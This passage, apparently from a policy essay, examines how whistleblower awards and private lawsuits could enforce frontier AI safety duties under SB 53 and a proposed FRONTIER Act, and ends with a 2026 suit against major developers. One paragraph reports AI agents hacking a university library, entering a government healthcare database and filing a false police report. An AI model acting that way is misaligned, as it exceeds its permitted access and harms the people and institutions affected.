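Only four of the 30 had used a legal process that could have paid them, so their motives are weak evidence that money doesn't matter much. Beri and Baker also cite a review of experiments which found that rewards make people more likely to report wrongdoing. The experiments had mixed results on whether rewards weaken people's moral motives. In an earlier study of 26 people who had brought qui tam suits against drug companies, the main motives were integrity, justice and altruism, even though all of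 them stood to gain financially. Half reported health problems caused by stress.

Beri and Baker acknowledge the sample's weaknesses. It contains only whistleblowers who got attention and became famous, so it can't show what stopped everyone else. Anonymous whistleblowers rarely become famous, which probably explains much of the 13 percent. Even in a random sample, a rate of 60 percent based on 30 cases could be wrong by more than 15 percentage points either way. None of the cases involved a frontier developer.

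Perhaps the most useful finding for legislators is that in at least 40 percent of the cases, the whistleblower had doubted that anyone would act on the report. Such doubt can discourage reporting, and an award programme does little to reduce it, because the agency can still ignore the tip. A right to sue at least lets the evaluator put her evidence before a judge.

### What a new law would have to settle

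A relator can sue only over the breach of a legal duty, and Sayidali and colleagues point out that many of the most serious risks from frontier AI aren't yet illegal. Some existing duties are also too vague for private suits. The table sorts typical duties by how easily a court could tell whether a developer had broken them.

| Duty | Could a court tell? |
|---|---|
| Run a named test on each version | Yes, from the test log |
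| Hire an independent auditor every year | Yes |
| Report test results truthfully | Usually, by comparing the report with the data |
| Report a critical incident within 15 days | The date is clear, but the parties may dispute whether the incident was critical |
| Follow the developer's own safety framework | Only if the framework is specific |
| Keep catastrophic risk acceptably low | Rarely, because experts disagree |

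The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House in July 2026, contains duties of both kinds. According to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, developers that train a model with more than 10^26 calculations would have to publish transparency reports and report incidents. Those that also have $50 million in revenue and have spent $1 billion on AI development over three years would have to register, publish a safety framework and hire an independent auditor every year. An evaluator could easily show that her employer had not hired an auditor.

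She would have more trouble with the bill's definition of catastrophic risk. *The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) excludes information that is publicly available "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than an AI model. The developer's review committee used similar reasoning when it dismissed 30 successful attacks because most of the answers were already online.

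Bloomberg Government criticises SB 53 for protecting employees who report catastrophic risks but not those who report wider harms, such as biased hiring software or damage to children's mental health. That criticism is fair for a law that protects people's jobs, but a narrow scope makes more sense for a right to sue over safety violations, because a relator can cost a company a lot of money by suing over a vaguely defined duty.

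Private suits could also make developers' duties vaguer. SB 53 requires developers to follow frameworks that they write themselves, so a developer that expected employees to sue over every broken promise would have good reason to promise less. To prevent this, somebody other than the developer has to write the requirements. *Certified Safe* proposes a process copied from the way aviation regulators approve aircraft. The regulator would list specific requirements for each model, and the developer would plan an experiment to meet each one. An evaluator could check such a list line by line. A bill in the Utah Legislature takes the simpler approach of banning materially false statements about certain risks and imposing civil penalties.

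The size of the penalty matters as much as the relator's percentage. At SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation, the developer in the revised case would owe at most $2 million. An award of 15 to 30 percent would then be $300,000 to $600,000, around a year's pay for an engineer at a frontier developer. Gitau and colleagues propose a maximum fine for retaliation of 1 percent of worldwide revenue. If a safety law used that maximum instead, a company with $20 billion in revenue could owe $200 million, and even a 5 percent award would be $10 million. Beri and Baker argue that sanctions should exceed what the company expected to gain from breaking the law. The rest of the money could go to the state's general budget or, perhaps more usefully, to the agency that checks the tests.

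Legislators would also have to decide how much control to give an agency. Under PAGA, an employee must notify the state about two months before suing, but officials investigate very few of these notices. Under Proposition 65, a plaintiff must also consult an expert and give the attorney general a certificate stating that the case has merit. An AI law could require a similar certificate from an independent tester who had seen the evidence.

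It could also keep complaints under seal while the agency investigates, which would protect trade secrets and any working attack instructions in the evidence. For the same reason, the Institute for Law & AI recommends designating an office to receive AI whistleblowers' reports. A veto would let that office block weak suits, but also strong ones that embarrassed the government.

The last choice is whether an evaluator must first report the problem inside the company. A manager who learns of a skipped test can have it run within days, sooner than a court could order it, but he can also fabricate a log. The SEC doesn't require employees to report internally first. If an employee does so and then goes to the SEC within 120 days, it treats her report as made on the earlier date. The SEC usually denies awards to compliance staff and internal auditors, with some exceptions, including one for those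 who wait 120 days after reporting internally. An AI law that copied this exclusion unchanged could bar many safety evaluators from awards, because their jobs are similar. A better rule might let the evaluator choose whether to report internally first, and preserve her claim to an award while the company fixes the problem.

### Objections

Opponents can point to the false-marking suits and the two people who sent the SEC many tips as evidence that rewards attract weak allegations. Baker and colleagues warn that some people might invent allegations. An evaluator could claim that nobody ran a test when she hadn't seen the log, or could wait a year to report a breach so that the penalties, and her share of them, grew.

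Beri and Baker answer that false reports matter mainly when they succeed. If an agency often punished innocent companies, obeying the law would no longer protect a developer, and it would have less reason to obey. An agency that discards nearly all false reports avoids this. That argument works well for an award programme, in which a worthless tip takes the government an hour to read, but less well for private suits, because the company has to pay lawyers even to defeat a false allegation. Requiring a certificate of merit would help, and so would making a relator who invented her evidence pay the developer's legal costs.

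These lawsuits might also make evaluators write less candidly. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) warns that a review showing a company knew about a possible harm and didn't respond might help prove negligence in court, and that legal concerns can lead employees to censor themselves. If any worrying memo could be used as evidence, managers might ask evaluators to raise concerns by phone instead. Evaluators might also trust each other less if one of them could earn millions by reporting the others.

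Legislators can reduce this problem by penalising false reports and missing tests but never bad results. If a developer found a dangerous capability and reported it accurately, the evaluator's memo would then not expose it to a penalty and would be evidence that it had tested honestly. Legislators could also require developers to keep test logs for several years and treat a missing log as a violation. Evaluators would probably still be somewhat less candid, because someone else could use the memo to sue the developer for negligence.

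The pressure to settle is harder to deal with. A company may pay to end a weak case if losing could cost it billions. In the early 2000s a California law firm sued large numbers of small businesses, many of them car repair shops, over minor breaches, and offered to settle for a few thousand dollars each. It used the state's unfair competition law, which then let anyone sue on behalf of the public. In 2004 voters limited private suits under that law to people who had lost money or property.

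Capping the penalty for each untested version would remove much of this pressure. Requiring a judge to approve every settlement, as PAGA does, would also remove much of it, because a judge can reject a deal that pays the lawyers without getting the test run. Frontier developers can afford to defend themselves far better than a car repair shop can. A small company that adapts someone else's model lacks that advantage, which is a good reason to limit the right to suits against the largest developers.

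### The suit that needs no insider

In November 2026, four non-profits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in a San Francisco court under the same unfair competition law. The non-profits are Public Citizen, the Heat Initiative, the Irreplaceable Education Fund and the Alliance for Secure AI. They want an injunction, a court order requiring the companies to do or stop doing something, and they don't need to prove a false statement or a government contract to get one.

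They don't need an employee's secrets either. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* relies heavily on news reports and the companies' own statements. It describes AI agents that tried to hack a university's digital library, got into an Australian government healthcare database and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. It also cites Anthropic's share-sale filing, in which the company warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI accident.

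The groups must still satisfy the limit that voters imposed in 2004. In a 2023 case against the insurer Aetna, the California Supreme Court held that an organisation can do so by spending staff time and money on responding to the practice it is suing over, but money spent on the lawsuit doesn't count. The companies will probably argue that these groups would have campaigned against AI anyway.

If the groups win, they won't receive any share of a penalty, because private plaintiffs can't collect penalties under this law. A court could order changes much sooner than a qui tam suit usually ends, but it would have to decide exactly what to order. The complaint states that "Defendants must be stopped," but a judge would need something far more specific. An order to run a particular test before each release would be easier to write and enforce than an order to make AI safe.

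Plaintiffs may also be able to enforce SB 53 through the unfair competition law. California courts have long let plaintiffs use that law to challenge breaches of other laws, including some that give private parties no right to sue, unless the legislature has ruled this out. Only the attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53, but a group with standing might argue that it can still seek an injunction. In the revised case, the group could ask the judge to order the developer to run the misuse test it had promised.

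To do that, the group would have to know that the developer had skipped the test, and the only public record is a system card reporting that the model passed. The evaluator could tell the group's lawyers, but that would be riskier for her than telling the attorney general, because most whistleblower laws protect reports to officials and managers but may not protect voluntary help to a private plaintiff.
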